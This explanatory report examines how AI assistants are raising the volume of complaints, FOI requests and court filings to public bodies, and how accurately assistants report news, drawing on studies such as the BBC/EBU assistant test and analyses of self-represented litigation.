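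These figures can't show how common flooding is, or that AI caused any particular surge. The search included only services where somebody had already blamed AI, and only 25 of the 84 cases have figures over time. Policy changes, economic hardship and publicity also increase demand, and some of the surges began before OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. The method probably misses cases too, because an official may recognise a chatbot's style in a long letter but not in a tick-box form.

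Schmitz and colleagues reply that any other explanation would need many officials, in different countries and services, to have made the same mistake independently. That is a fair point, but officials read the same news about AI, and an office with a backlog has some reason to blame the backlog on something outside the office.

The text of the requests is better evidence that people are using AI. *Generative complaints*, by the British journalist Rosenbaum, cites an American study that found signs of AI writing in 18% of complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator. Some of those people would have complained without AI. Rosenbaum also obtained three years of monthly figures from a dozen British complaints bodies. The overall trend was upward, but none of the bodies seems to have formally analysed AI's part in it, and Rosenbaum calls the evidence circumstantial.

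### Housing, property tax and freedom of information

The Housing Ombudsman, which handles complaints from social housing residents in England, made 7,082 decisions in 2024–25, up 42% in two years, according to the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman's *Demand across the public service ombudsman landscape* (2025). That was the steepest rise among the six schemes in the briefing. However, the Housing Ombudsman isn't among the three schemes listed as having noticed more AI-written complaints, which is a reason for caution about attributing the rise to AI.

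A ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Housing Ombudsman Service* reports a 500% rise in demand since 2021, a starting point before ChatGPT existed. Local Government Lawyer's *Housing Ombudsman reveals “sobering” 323% rise in severe maladministration findings* reports that the Ombudsman attributed an earlier spike to poor property conditions, new laws, media attention and the inquest into the death of Awaab Ishak, a two-year-old who had lived in a mouldy flat. The inquest ended in November 2022, the month ChatGPT came out, so a rise in complaints starting then could reflect either ChatGPT or the causes the Ombudsman listed.

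In the Netherlands, homeowners can object to the municipal valuation that determines their property tax. Schmitz and colleagues list these objections among their more serious cases, because a successful one is worth money and they used to be hard to file, which kept numbers down. The Dutch responded with a reform that stopped companies that object on owners' behalf from collecting fees on certain types of request. Firms in many countries filed claims in bulk for profit long before chatbots, and AI cuts their costs as well as citizens'. The reform removes firms' reason to file hopeless objections and leaves owners free to object, though those who relied on a firm may now need other help.

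The Australian government has considered bringing back fees for freedom of information (FOI) requests, citing a wave of AI-generated ones. Such requests ask a public body to release documents or data it holds. AI's effect on the number of requests is hard to measure. In Britain, for example, requests to central government departments rose by 21% in 2025, from 38,536 to 46,545, and Rosenbaum (2026), in *Asking for more*, suspects that AI was one of the reasons. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which oversees the law, suspects this too, but its *Freedom of information (FOI) and artificial intelligence* says only that AI "may explain" the rise.

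But from January to March 2026, a wider group of central government bodies received 20,592 requests, 10% fewer than a year earlier and the lowest first-quarter figure since 2023 (*Freedom of Information statistics*, 2026). People are unlikely to have used AI less in early 2026, so something else must have outweighed any effect it had on the number of requests.

The Department of Justice's *Agency Fiscal Year 2025 Annual Report Data Published on FOIA.gov* shows that requests in the United States rose by 13% in the 2025 fiscal year, but they had been rising every year since 2020. Irish Legal News' *FOI requests rise to record levels* (2026) reports that requests in Ireland rose by 11% in 2025 and have risen by 65% since the country changed its law in 2014. That law abolished a €15 application fee and made many more public bodies subject to requests, and either change would have increased requests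 even without AI.

### Valid requests and weak ones

When a grandmother learns from an assistant that she qualifies for Guardian's Allowance and claims it, she adds to the office's work, but she is also doing what Parliament intended. A rise in requests is therefore a different kind of problem if most of the new ones are valid.

Ombudsmen publish the share of complaints they uphold, which seems to offer a test.

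| Ombudsman | Complaints considered, 2024–25 | Rise since 2022–23 | Share upheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parliamentary and Health Service | 9,692 | 25% | 75% |
| Local Government and Social Care | 12,611 | 25% | 83% |
| Housing | 7,082 | 42% | 71% |
| Scottish Public Services | 3,065 | 39% | 86% |

The Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman takes these rates as a sign that the complaints concern real failings. In Scotland, the rate even rose as complaints increased. But ombudsmen filter out many weak complaints before they investigate. The Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman's contact centre received more than 123,000 enquiries that year, and a large increase in weak ones could overwhelm the staff who answer them without changing the uphold rate. Similarly, in the worked example, weak requests grew fivefold but the success rate fell by only three points. The schemes also count complaints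 and uphold rates differently.

In housing, findings of poor property condition rose by 43%, much faster than investigations, according to Housing Management & Maintenance's *Housing Ombudsman’s Annual Complaint Review shows signs of cautious optimism*. Residents seem to have been complaining about real damp and disrepair, whether or not they wrote the letters themselves.

There is also evidence of weak and false requests. German claimants now challenge more refusals when a lot of money is at stake, but Schmitz and colleagues found no evidence that their chances of winning have improved. In Brazil, people have applied for disability benefit with AI-generated medical certificates. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *Embracing AI's transformational impact on consumer complaints* reports that in a small sample of cases, up to a third of replies to the Service's initial assessments appeared to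 come from AI or rely heavily on it. Some of these replies helped, but others cited invented laws or past decisions, which caseworkers had to check. A weak two-paragraph complaint is quick to reject, but one with a dozen precise citations can take hours. Even so, the Service says this is not yet a major operational problem.

The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau received 2.6 million complaints in 2025, up 90% in a year, according to National Mortgage News' *Experts weigh whether CFPB database tweaks help or hurt*. Joann Needleman, a lawyer specialising in financial regulation, blames bots and credit repair firms, which send automated disputes to remove accurate but damaging entries from people's credit records. She says real disputes are getting lost among the duplicates. Chi Chi Wu of the National Consumer Law Center says credit bureaus are bad at telling real disputes from duplicates,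 and have rejected thousands of disputes after too little review. Neither gives a figure for how many of the new complaints are valid.

### How governments can respond

Governments responded in 56% of the cases that Schmitz and colleagues found, mostly with narrow steps such as guidance on using AI. They made filing harder in 17% of cases, made small changes to the service in 15%, and introduced their own AI tools in 25%. The main options differ in who bears the burden.

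| Response | Speed | Cost to the public body | Who may lose out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fees | Fast where a payment system exists | Low, with some income | People short of cash, and people whose requests mainly benefit others |
| Identity checks | Fast where a digital identity exists, otherwise slow | High to build, lower to run | People without documents, devices or digital skills |
| Caps on requests | Fast | Low | People who share a phone or computer, or have several problems at once |
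| Redesign | Often years | High at the start | People who can't use the new form, if it replaces other routes |
| AI in processing | Fairly fast for single steps | Moderate, with continuing payments to suppliers | People with unusual cases |

Fees work very well in the model, but in practice they could shut out people with strong cases. After the 80% cut in costs, a £30 fee would raise the range of filing costs to between £30 and £90. In the model, everyone with a strong case would still file, since filing is worth £120 to them, and nobody with a weak case would. But a person with £10 in the bank can't pay £30 for a good chance of £300, and a refund for successful claims would arrive too late to help. An FOI request may bring the requester no money, so a fee could deter a volunteer looking into a hospital's safety record before it deters a company looking for sales leads. In many places it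 is also illegal to charge people for applying for welfare.

Extra paperwork is now a poor deterrent. It used to put off anyone short of time or patience, but Loosemore points out that agents don't get bored. A longer form would mostly deter people without an agent. Tests meant to tell people from software are also poor deterrents, because AI can now pass many of them. Closing the online route may only delay complaints. The Pensions Ombudsman's web form was unavailable for a period in 2023, and Rosenbaum's figures show a rush of complaints once it came back.

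Caps can stop one sender from filing hundreds of duplicates. The CFPB has considered limiting complaints from each phone number or internet address, and requiring a two-step login. Dean Kaplan runs a debt collection company, and his industry would get fewer complaints under a cap, but he objects that poor families often share a phone line and that people in a crisis file from libraries, shelters and legal aid offices, where everyone has the same internet address. Older people may struggle with the login. A cap on the number of filings also wouldn't stop someone from sending a single letter of 4,000 pages.

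Checking identity lets an office cap requests per person instead of per phone or address. It can also save both sides effort if the office fills in what it already knows. Schmitz and colleagues recommend adding digital identity to the most exposed services before a surge in requests, since few governments could build it during one.

Redesigning a service can also remove the need to ask. An office with access to death and Child Benefit records could write to families who may qualify for Guardian's Allowance. Paying everyone who is entitled costs more, though. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions plans its benefit budgets around past take-up, so a government that made claiming easy might have to find more money or cut the payments. Schmitz and colleagues expect governments to use fees and other barriers first, because these work quickly.

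AI tools can help an office sort and summarise what arrives. About 40 schools use an AI-assisted platform to log and manage complaints and help draft replies, according to Local Government Lawyer. If a parent's assistant writes to the school's assistant, a long correspondence can build up that neither the parent nor the head teacher has read properly. The Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman has launched an assistant for complainants but promised that a person will continue to make every decision, Carey reports in *Ombudsman launches new AI assistant for complainants*. This keeps someone answerable for the decisions, but it also limits how much time the tools can save.

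Some offices have asked people to write less. In its *Policy on the Use of AI tools to prepare material for correspondence*, Ireland's Office of the Ombudsman asks complainants for a plain account in their own words. This approach costs offices almost nothing and could help with long letters, but it is harder for people who write badly, and they may be the people AI helps most.

British FOI law already lets public bodies refuse requests that are vexatious or would cost too much to answer. Local Government Lawyer's *Researchers warn of "agentic flooding" of public services with AI generated communications* notes that the ICO's guidance on vexatious requests is based on their burden, motive and value, not on how people produced them. This is the right test, because the use of a chatbot doesn't determine whether a request is valuable or abusive.

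The Housing Ombudsman is funding more capacity by charging landlords more. It raised their annual fee by a fifth, from £8.03 to £9.64 per home, and promised to resolve 80% of cases within 12 months and all of them within 18 (Housing Ombudsman, 2026). It is also exploring fees that recognise good complaint handling, which would give landlords a reason to settle problems early. Complainants pay nothing, but tenants may still bear part of the cost because social landlords depend heavily on rent.

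### Fixing the cause of many complaints

mySociety thinks public bodies should look for ways to make one person's request useful to others. It runs WhatDoTheyKnow, a website that sends FOI requests and publishes them with the answers. The next person with the same question can read the answer instead of asking again. Its site for reporting potholes and broken street lights, FixMyStreet, avoids duplicates in a similar way. A chatbot usually helps each user separately, so a hundred neighbours with the same broken lift may send a hundred different letters.

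By this argument, an ombudsman would do better to fix the system that produced the complaints. Suppose 300 tenants of one landlord complain about damp, and each case takes ten hours. Separate investigations would take 3,000 hours. A joint investigation of the landlord's repairs service might take 400 hours, plus an hour per tenant to settle compensation, for a total of 700. The landlord would also have to change how it handles repairs, which could prevent further complaints.

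The figures are invented, and the saving depends on the cases being alike. A tenant with a sick child can't wait for a long inquiry into the landlord's methods. An ombudsman also needs individual complaints to discover the pattern, and mySociety accepts this when it calls for better statistics on what people are asking for. So systemic work can replace much repeated casework, but not the first cases or the urgent ones.

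Some requests, such as benefit claims, mainly concern the person making them. For these, mySociety suggests rewarding clear, accurate and short applications. It also wants offices that have to ration their time to say openly how they do it. The ICO gives priority to FOI complaints with a wider public benefit. The British Academy, which funds research, draws lots among applications that score above a certain level, so applicants don't have to write ever longer ones to stand out.

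Planning disputes are harder because one side can usually win only if the other loses. AI lets both sides send more objections and letters of support, which makes more work for everyone without helping them agree. mySociety would like residents and developers to work out together what they can accept, but it does not explain how to involve people who want nothing built.

### More complainants and less time for each

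When requests take little effort to file, more people can hold public bodies to account. In *When AI meets weaponized incompetence*, Beckett (2026) describes asking the European Commission for papers on nicotine policy and says it often ignored requests for months or years. Beckett is now building an agent to file requests and appeal against refusals. With such an agent, institutions could no longer rely on people getting tired and giving up. People who seldom complained before may also benefit. Rosenbaum interprets the American evidence as a sign that AI particularly helps those who are less fluent in English.

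Under Bovens's definition, though, the forum has to question the public body and judge what it did, and both take time. If requests rise from 450 to 1,250, as in the worked example, the same staff can give each one only 36% of the time they did before. A complaint to the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman already waits an average of 67 days for assessment. A hurried investigator is more likely to accept the first explanation a department offers, so a department that has behaved badly can benefit when the ombudsman is overloaded.

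Large numbers of submissions also become harder to interpret. Newport City Council in Wales has reported a growing "wave" of AI-assisted comments and complaints, and *AI-assisted emails to council adding to ‘volume and complexity’ of staff workload* (Thomas, 2026) describes a concern that these could obscure important issues. Christopher Cabaldon, a former mayor of West Sacramento, told Planning Magazine that the effort of taking part used to help politicians judge what mattered to people. Effort was never a fair measure, because it favoured residents with free evenings, but AI makes it less reliable without providing a better one.

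A public body must also be willing to act on the complaints it receives. The CFPB uses complaints as an early warning of which companies to investigate. Its acting director has cut enforcement and supervision, so even perfectly sorted complaints would now lead to fewer consequences.

People who can't get documents from the Commission can complain to the European Ombudsman, where transparency and accountability made up 38% of inquiries in 2025. The Law Society of Ireland's *AI-driven complaints swamp EU ombudsman* suggests that the office is struggling with complaints written with AI. If the Commission keeps refusing Beckett's requests, complaints filed by Beckett's agent will add to the Ombudsman's queue and lengthen Beckett's own wait.

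## News read through AI assistants

People often complain about a public body after reading about it in the news. The Housing Ombudsman gave media attention as one reason for an earlier rise in complaints, and reporters at The Markup exposed the bad advice from New York's MyCity chatbot. Voters, members of parliament and ombudsmen all learn from journalists what public bodies have done. If an assistant garbles the news they read, they may wrongly blame a council or never hear about what it has done.

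In May 2025 the BBC asked Perplexity, an AI search assistant, why refuse collectors in Birmingham had gone on strike. Under the heading "Key Quotes", the answer included a statement attributed to a Birmingham City Council spokesperson about the council's support for the workers affected. The BBC couldn't find the statement in the cited article or anywhere else, and concluded that Perplexity had probably made it up.

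### The broadcasters' test

The Birmingham question was part of an international test described in BBC/EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) is an alliance of public broadcasters. Twenty-two broadcasters from 18 countries, working in 14 languages, put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The questions came from real searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" Some broadcasters added questions about national and local stories.

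The organisers hid the assistants' names from the 271 journalists who reviewed the answers, 2,709 to the shared questions and 353 to the extra ones. The journalists rated each answer on accuracy, sources, the separation of fact from opinion, context, and whether it added opinions to the broadcaster's own reporting. They called an inaccuracy significant if it could materially mislead a reader, and applied a similar standard to the other criteria.

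Forty-five percent of the answers to the shared questions had at least one significant problem. Sourcing problems were the most common (31%), followed by problems with accuracy (20%) and missing context (14%). The assistants declined to answer only 17 of the 3,113 questions.

| Assistant | Any significant problem | Sourcing | Missing context | Quotations, where the answer had any |
|---|---|---|---|---|
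| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 13% | 20% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 23% | 4% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 10% | 11% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 10% | 11% |

Gemini raises the overall figure, since the other three assistants average about 34%. Its main weakness was sourcing, and 42% of its answers had no link to a specific page. Leaving quotations aside, 14% of Gemini's answers had significant factual errors, slightly fewer than the 16% to 20% for the others. The 76% is therefore not the share of Gemini's answers that were false.

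The wording of the questions may explain some of Gemini's trouble. Each question began by asking the assistant to use a particular broadcaster's material where possible, and Gemini often named the broadcaster without linking to anything it had published. Few ordinary users would ask this way. But many of the broadcasters normally block AI companies' software from their websites and lifted the blocks for the test, so ordinary users may get answers based on poorer sources.

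The reviewers also worked for the organisations whose reporting they were checking. They knew the stories well, but public broadcasters have an interest in the result because they want regulators to make their work more prominent in assistants. The share of answers with significant problems ranged from 26% to 67% across broadcasters, and some of that spread may come from stricter reviewers rather than worse answers.

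Several of the errors concerned the law or the conduct of public bodies. According to one Gemini answer, it would become illegal to buy disposable vapes in Britain, but the ban covered only selling and supplying them. ChatGPT's answer about Peter Sullivan, who spent 38 years in prison before a court quashed his murder conviction, wrongly stated that Merseyside Police had reopened the case after his exoneration. The force had begun the new investigation while the appeal was still under way, and the BBC's reviewer called the error "materially unfair to Merseyside Police".

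Other errors favoured the authorities. When Radio-Canada asked Copilot how Trump had calculated his tariffs, the assistant gave the White House's explanation as fact, although several economists had rejected it. This may harm accountability more than a wrong date would, because the reader doesn't learn that anyone disagreed.

### What newer tests add

The EBU (2025) wanted to continue the research on a rolling basis. In July 2026 it called for enforceable accountability from AI companies, but Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still quotes the 2025 figures. AI companies have since released several generations of models, so those figures are a poor guide to today's assistants.

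In two rounds of tests using the BBC's own questions, the share of assistants' answers with significant problems fell from 51% in December 2024 to 37% in mid-2025. The real improvement may have been larger, because the first round used paid versions of some assistants and the second used only free ones. But the second round probably had fewer fast-moving stories, and it would have been easier as a result, because assistants handle such stories badly.

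More recent tests have had mixed results. NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, wrote queries based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Huo (2026) reports in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* that chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than search engines to repeat them uncritically. The AI summaries above search results did worse. This test is especially useful because it compares chatbots with what many people would otherwise use.

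In September, however, Reporters Without Borders found chatbots giving users material from sanctioned Russian state outlets, according to Euronews' *AI serves up content from Russia's sanctioned state outlets, RSF finds* (2026). The two findings are compatible, since a chatbot can reject a well-known falsehood and still rely on a propaganda outlet in another answer. Jordaan (2026), in *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure*, describes a similar gap, with chatbots getting facts right but failing on context and judgement.

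### Who gets news this way

*Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), a chapter of the Reuters Institute's annual Digital News Report, reports that 10% of people in the countries it covers use chatbots for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier. The figure is 17% in the youngest age group and 5% in the oldest. Only 1% call chatbots their main source of news. Most of the growth came from parts of Asia, Africa, Latin America, and southern and eastern Europe. Press Gazette reports no growth in Britain or the United States.

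Many more people come across AI-written answers without going to a chatbot. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) summarises a separate survey of nine countries, in which 57% of respondents had seen such an answer in a search engine in the past week. The survey doesn't show how many of those answers were about news.

According to the Reuters Institute, 20% of people trust news from chatbots, compared with 37% who trust most news most of the time. Among people who use chatbots, the share who trust news from them rises to 44%. In Simon's survey, more people said they used AI because it was faster and easier (64%) than because its information was more reliable (21%).

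Assistants might bring news to people who usually avoid it because they find it too long or hard to follow. About a third of those who use chatbots for news ask for summaries, and 30% use them to make news easier to understand. So far, though, people who already follow the news closely are the most likely to use chatbots for it. The Reuters Institute found that 18% of the heaviest news consumers do so, compared with 7% of people who get news once a day. The survey can't show how much news chatbot users would have read without one, so some may be better informed than before.

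### From fewer visits to less reporting

Publishers fear that readers who get an answer from an assistant won't visit the news site, so the publisher will earn less and employ fewer reporters. Assistants would then have less new reporting to draw on, and their answers would get worse.

The best evidence is about visits to websites. The randomised experiment on Google's AI summaries and the Pew study of browsing both found fewer clicks when a summary appeared, but they covered all kinds of searches. The effect on news may be smaller, because Google restricts summaries on some searches about breaking stories. Explainers and background articles are probably more affected than the day's headlines. According to BBC/EBU, the Financial Times has reported a 25% to 30% fall in readers arriving from search.

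Most of the evidence on chatbots is self-reported. Across 27 countries, the Reuters Institute found that 4% of people say they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original news source, compared with 19% from search engines and 17% from social media. But only 9% of people in those countries use chatbots for news, so the 4% is nearly half of those users. That seems high, and people may be giving the answer they think they should. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links.

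Publishers were also losing revenue long before chatbots. The Pew Research Center estimates that advertising revenue at American newspapers fell from about $49 billion in 2006 to under $10 billion in 2022, and ChatGPT came out only at the end of that year. Chatbot use for news isn't growing in Britain, so a recent fall in a British newspaper's search traffic is more likely to come from AI summaries or something unrelated to AI than from readers moving to chatbots.

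The effect on revenue is mostly inferred. Suppose a local news site gets half its visits from search and loses 25% to 30% of those search visits, as the Financial Times did. Its total visits would fall by about 13% to 15%. If its advertising income of £8,000 a month fell in proportion, it would lose £1,000 to £1,200 a month, perhaps the cost of a part-time reporter. A site that relies on subscriptions might lose less at first, because subscribers often come to it directly, but fewer new readers would discover it.

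The effect on reporting is also inferred. By Pew's count, American newspapers employed about 71,000 newsroom staff in 2008 and 31,000 in 2020, which shows how much newsrooms can shrink when newspapers lose a large share of their income. It doesn't show that AI has eliminated reporting jobs, and some newsrooms may use AI to save money.

The last step, that less reporting leads to worse answers, is the least certain. When the BBC asked about bird flu, Copilot answered that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, citing a BBC article from 2006. Newer coverage existed, so the error came from the search and not from a lack of reporting. But a lack of reporting could cause the same error, because even a perfect search would find only the old article.

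### Licensing deals

Some publishers now license their work to AI companies. OpenAI has agreements with the Associated Press, Axel Springer, the Financial Times and News Corp. The New York Times has licensed its journalism to Amazon but is suing OpenAI and Microsoft for using it to train their models without permission (see Cherwell, 2026, an Oxford student newspaper). A deal can let a company train models on a publisher's archive, have its assistant fetch current articles and quote them with links, or do both.

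A fixed fee gives a publisher income that doesn't depend on clicks. It may also affect which outlets people hear from. Suppose a regional newspaper blocks AI companies' software and has no deal, while a national newspaper has one. If someone asks an assistant about the regional hospital, it might rely on the national paper's occasional article instead of the regional paper's months of coverage.

Small outlets are at a disadvantage in these negotiations because a contract with a weekly newspaper takes lawyers' time and gives the AI company little text. State propaganda outlets don't need licence fees and want as many readers as possible, so they benefit from leaving their pages open to AI. This may be one reason they turn up in chatbots' answers, though the companies' search systems matter too. In the Icelandic test, a small change in the required format determined whether Gemini cited the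 public broadcaster, so an outlet's absence from the answers doesn't prove that a commercial deal shut it out.

AI companies gain from citing well-known outlets. *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands* (Reeves, 2026) argues from a survey that people's trust in an AI answer depends on the news brands it cites. When the answer is wrong, it also harms the outlet. In research cited by the BBC and EBU, 42% of British adults said they would trust a news source less if an AI summary of its work contained errors.

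### Councils and courts

Local news is the hardest case because so few people report it. An assistant can compare dozens of outlets' accounts of a national election, but a council's planning committee meeting may have one reporter or none.

When no reporter covers a council, an assistant still has the council's agendas, minutes and press releases. It could summarise these well, which would help residents who would never read a 200-page planning file. But officials write the minutes, and they may leave out an awkward question from the public or a councillor's conflict of interest. Voters would then have to judge the council by its own account. Courts can leave even less of a record. Hearings in the magistrates' courts of England and Wales, which deal with most criminal cases, generally produce no public transcript.

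The economists Pengjie Gao, Chang Lee and Dermot Murphy found that borrowing costs for American local governments rose by 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points after a local newspaper closed. On a $100 million loan, that is $50,000 to $110,000 a year. They attribute the rise to weaker scrutiny of local government. Their data come from before ChatGPT, so they show what local governments could lose if AI causes newspapers to close, but they are not evidence that AI has done so.

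Some local reporting doesn't depend on website visits. The BBC pays for about 165 reporters who work in local newsrooms and cover councils, and it doesn't lose licence-fee income when someone reads only an AI summary. But this provides fewer than one reporter for every two main councils in the United Kingdom.

It is also unclear how accurately assistants report local news. The shared questions in the broadcasters' test were about stories of global interest, and the overall error rates leave out answers to local questions, including the one about Birmingham.

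### Getting a correction

If the BBC had published the error about Merseyside Police, the force could have complained to the BBC and then to the regulator, Ofcom. The BBC could have corrected its article for every later reader. An assistant writes a new answer each time, so there is no single text to correct, and the people who read the old answer are unlikely to hear about the mistake. A council may never find out that an assistant has misquoted it in someone's private conversation.

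A misquoted council has little legal recourse. English councils have been unable to sue for libel since a 1993 ruling against Derbyshire County Council, because the courts want public bodies to remain open to criticism. A named official can sue but must show serious harm, which a bland invented quotation would rarely cause. British and EU data protection law lets people ask a company to correct inaccurate personal data about them, but that wouldn't have helped in Birmingham, because the invented quotation was attributed to an unnamed spokesperson.

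News outlets may have other legal claims. The New York Times argues in its lawsuit that false text attributed to it damages its trademark, but few local newspapers could afford a case like that. They can report an error to the AI company, but the company may not respond.

The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) have published a guide to the errors assistants make with news, which developers can choose to use. They also want AI companies to publish their error rates for each language and country. Those figures would make it easier to question a company, but a council misquoted by an assistant would still need a way to get that error corrected.

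An outlet can also block AI companies from its website, which may keep its articles out of an assistant's answers but can't stop the assistant from using its name. When CBC, the Canadian broadcaster, asked how the Los Angeles fires had started, Gemini attributed its explanation to CBC News but listed five sources, none of them from CBC.

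## Legal help from AI assistants

The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, estimated in 2022 that low-income Americans get no legal help, or not enough, with 92% of their substantial civil legal problems, such as evictions, debts and benefit disputes. It also found that they sought help for only about a quarter of these problems. *The Surge of Pro Se Plaintiffs* (2026) points out that Americans have no right to a lawyer in civil cases, and that most people on low to moderate incomes can't afford one.

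German benefit claimants also struggle to find a lawyer. A parliamentary question in the Bundestag put the number of specialists in social law, which covers benefits, at 1,619, about a seventh of the number in employment law. Low pay is one reason. Under the legal aid scheme, the state pays a lawyer €42 for advising a client, or €102 for also taking up the case with the authority (Sell, 2026, *Zwischen Ebbe und Flut*).

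Before chatbots, people without a lawyer relied on court help desks, legal aid clinics, websites that sold forms, and friends. Many did nothing.

### From an eviction notice to a court filing

Suppose a tenant in California finds a notice on her door demanding $2,500 in rent within three days, but she thinks she owes only $2,300. She asks an assistant what the notice means, and it answers that her landlord can't evict her without going to court and that a notice demanding more rent than the tenant owes is generally invalid. This is legal information that applies to any tenant in the state, and a court clerk could tell her the same.

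She then types in her own figures and asks what to do. If the assistant answers that her notice is invalid and that she needn't pay yet, it is applying the law to her facts, which American states generally treat as legal advice that only a lawyer may give. Mistakes also do more harm at this point. If she had forgotten a rent increase and really owed $2,500, paying within the three days would have saved her tenancy.

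If the landlord sues, the tenant has ten court days to respond on a form that lists possible defences. If she misses the deadline, the landlord can win without a judge hearing her side. The limit was five days until 2025, so an assistant relying on an old page could give her the wrong deadline. Typing her answers into the form is clerical work, but choosing which defences to tick is a legal decision.

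An AI agent might file a form for a tenant facing eviction, but she would have to speak for herself at the hearing. In American eviction cases, about 4% of tenants have a lawyer, compared with 83% of landlords, according to the National Coalition for a Civil Right to Counsel.

Under English law, anyone may give legal advice on most subjects, but only authorised people may conduct a court case for someone else. A company's assistant could lawfully tell a tenant that her notice was invalid, but the company would need authorisation to conduct her case.

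### The rise in American federal courts

State courts handle evictions, but the best data on people who sue without a lawyer comes from the federal courts. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, studied more than 4.5 million federal civil cases filed since 2005, leaving out prisoners' cases and mass litigation. At least one side had no lawyer in about 11% of cases until 2022, and in 16.8% by the 2025 fiscal year. The number of such cases rose 79%, from an average of 23,210 a year to 41,490. eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026) reports another 29,323 in 2026 as of May.

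Almost all the growth came from people bringing cases rather than defending them. It was concentrated in types of cases where people had often represented themselves before, such as civil rights and foreclosure, and was nearly absent in others, such as patents. In all but six states, the 2025 count was higher than in any year before ChatGPT. One would expect this pattern if AI had made complaints easier to write everywhere at once.

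Shah and Levy also ran an AI detector on 200 complaints from each year between 2019 and 2026. It flagged one of the 800 complaints from before 2023, and the share then rose from 1% in 2023 to 18% in early 2026. The sample included complaints written by lawyers, probably the majority, so 18% isn't the share of self-represented people who used AI. Shah and Levy don't claim that AI caused the rise in cases, because everyone got access to ChatGPT at the same time, which left no unaffected group for comparison.

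Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, found a similar rise and looked for signs of AI writing, such as unusually even sentence lengths, in 12,842 complaints by people without lawyers. The share with strong signs was 9.8 percentage points higher after ChatGPT's release than before. The average number of cases brought by self-represented plaintiffs rose from 4,152 to 6,423 a quarter, so about 35% of the later cases were above the earlier average. Detectable AI drafting could therefore explain less than a third of the increase. The comparison is rough because the text sample covers only two categories of case. AI may also have encouraged some people to sue even if they wrote the complaint themselves.

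Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* offers other explanations, namely growing household debt and the Trump administration's cuts to federal agencies that used to sue on behalf of people who can't afford to. Hardship alone seems too weak an explanation. Filings by people without lawyers rose by nearly 13% between 2007 and 2013, a period that included a severe recession, according to MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*. The cuts to enforcement may have contributed to the jump in 2025, but they can't explain the rise in 2024.

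The new cases have done about as well as the old ones. Among cases that ended within 180 days, Shah and Levy found that judges dismissed 60% before ChatGPT and 63% after, while settlements rose from 20% to 23%. Outright wins stayed below 1%. But because there were more cases, the number of settlements more than doubled, from about 390 to over 900 a quarter. Some of the people who settled presumably got money or a concession they would not otherwise have had.

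Complaints that look AI-written seem to do worse. Among the freely drafted complaints that Cohen-Sasson studied, judges dismissed 61.1% of those with strong signs of AI, compared with 53.6% of the rest, even though the AI-like complaints contained more legal citations. AI may have given weak complaints more citations without making them stronger. Cohen-Sasson suggests that AI may provide "access to drafting" without access to a remedy, though being heard at all has some value too.

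Courts' workload has grown faster than the number of cases. By mid-2025, filings, orders and other entries in the first 180 days of self-represented cases were up 158% per court. Entries per self-represented case rose 38%, and entries per case with lawyers on both sides rose 23%, possibly because lawyers use AI too. Even so, cases took no longer to finish. Federal judges have called the trend an "existential threat" while acknowledging that AI could improve access to justice, according to ArentFox Schiff's *AI-Powered Pro Se Litigation Is Flooding Federal Courts*.

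Benefit appeals are an exception. Cohen-Sasson found that the self-represented share of federal Social Security cases fell by 2.3 percentage points after ChatGPT's release. American lawyers can often take their fee from a successful claimant's back payments, so these claimants may have had less need for a substitute for a lawyer.

### German social courts

In Germany, by contrast, the surge centres on benefit cases. Urgent applications rose 55% in one state, North Rhine-Westphalia, according to the judges' association NRV (2026). Schmitz and colleagues describe this as a rise in caseload, but ordinary claims there rose much less, as Justiz NRW's *Geschäftsentwicklung der Klagen vor den Sozialgerichten* (2026) shows. The national figures come from a judges' journal cited in Walsroder Zeitung's *Sozialgerichte* (2026), and the most detailed local figures come from a social court's annual report,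 Sozialgericht Duisburg's *Pressebericht 2025* (2026).

| Change from 2024 to 2025 | Ordinary claims | Urgent applications |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | +10% | +47% |
| North Rhine-Westphalia | +9% | +55% |
| Duisburg | +10% | +53% |

Someone who can't wait for the full case can file an urgent application for a provisional decision. In Duisburg, urgent cases take less than two months on average, while ordinary ones take nearly fourteen. The applicant must show that the matter is urgent, but only has to show that the claim is probably right.

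Urgent applications to the Duisburg court rose from 705 to 1,080, mostly in the second half of the year, and the court attributes much of the increase to AI. Unusually many came from people without lawyers. Some applicants used AI because they didn't write German well, others because they couldn't find a lawyer. Judges had to search very long texts for the legal point and regularly found invented rulings or rules.

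The surge looks less dramatic in the court's longer record. The court received 1,273 urgent applications about basic income support in 2016 and only 728 in 2025. New cases per full-time judge rose by 21% in 2025, but about a third of that increase came from the court having fewer judges than the year before.

Hardship is a plausible rival explanation. The social courts of Hesse, another state, recorded almost 20% more cases in 2025 and pointed to the rising cost of living (Sozialgerichtsbarkeit Hessen, 2026). Nationally, urgent applications against jobcentres, which pay basic income support, rose by 125% in the first seven months of 2026. Sell cites an expert report that names growing financial pressure as a possible cause, and a charity worker who says jobcentres have become harsher. AI and hardship may also combine, since a family that has lost its rent money has a stronger reason to go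 to court, and AI makes it easier to apply.

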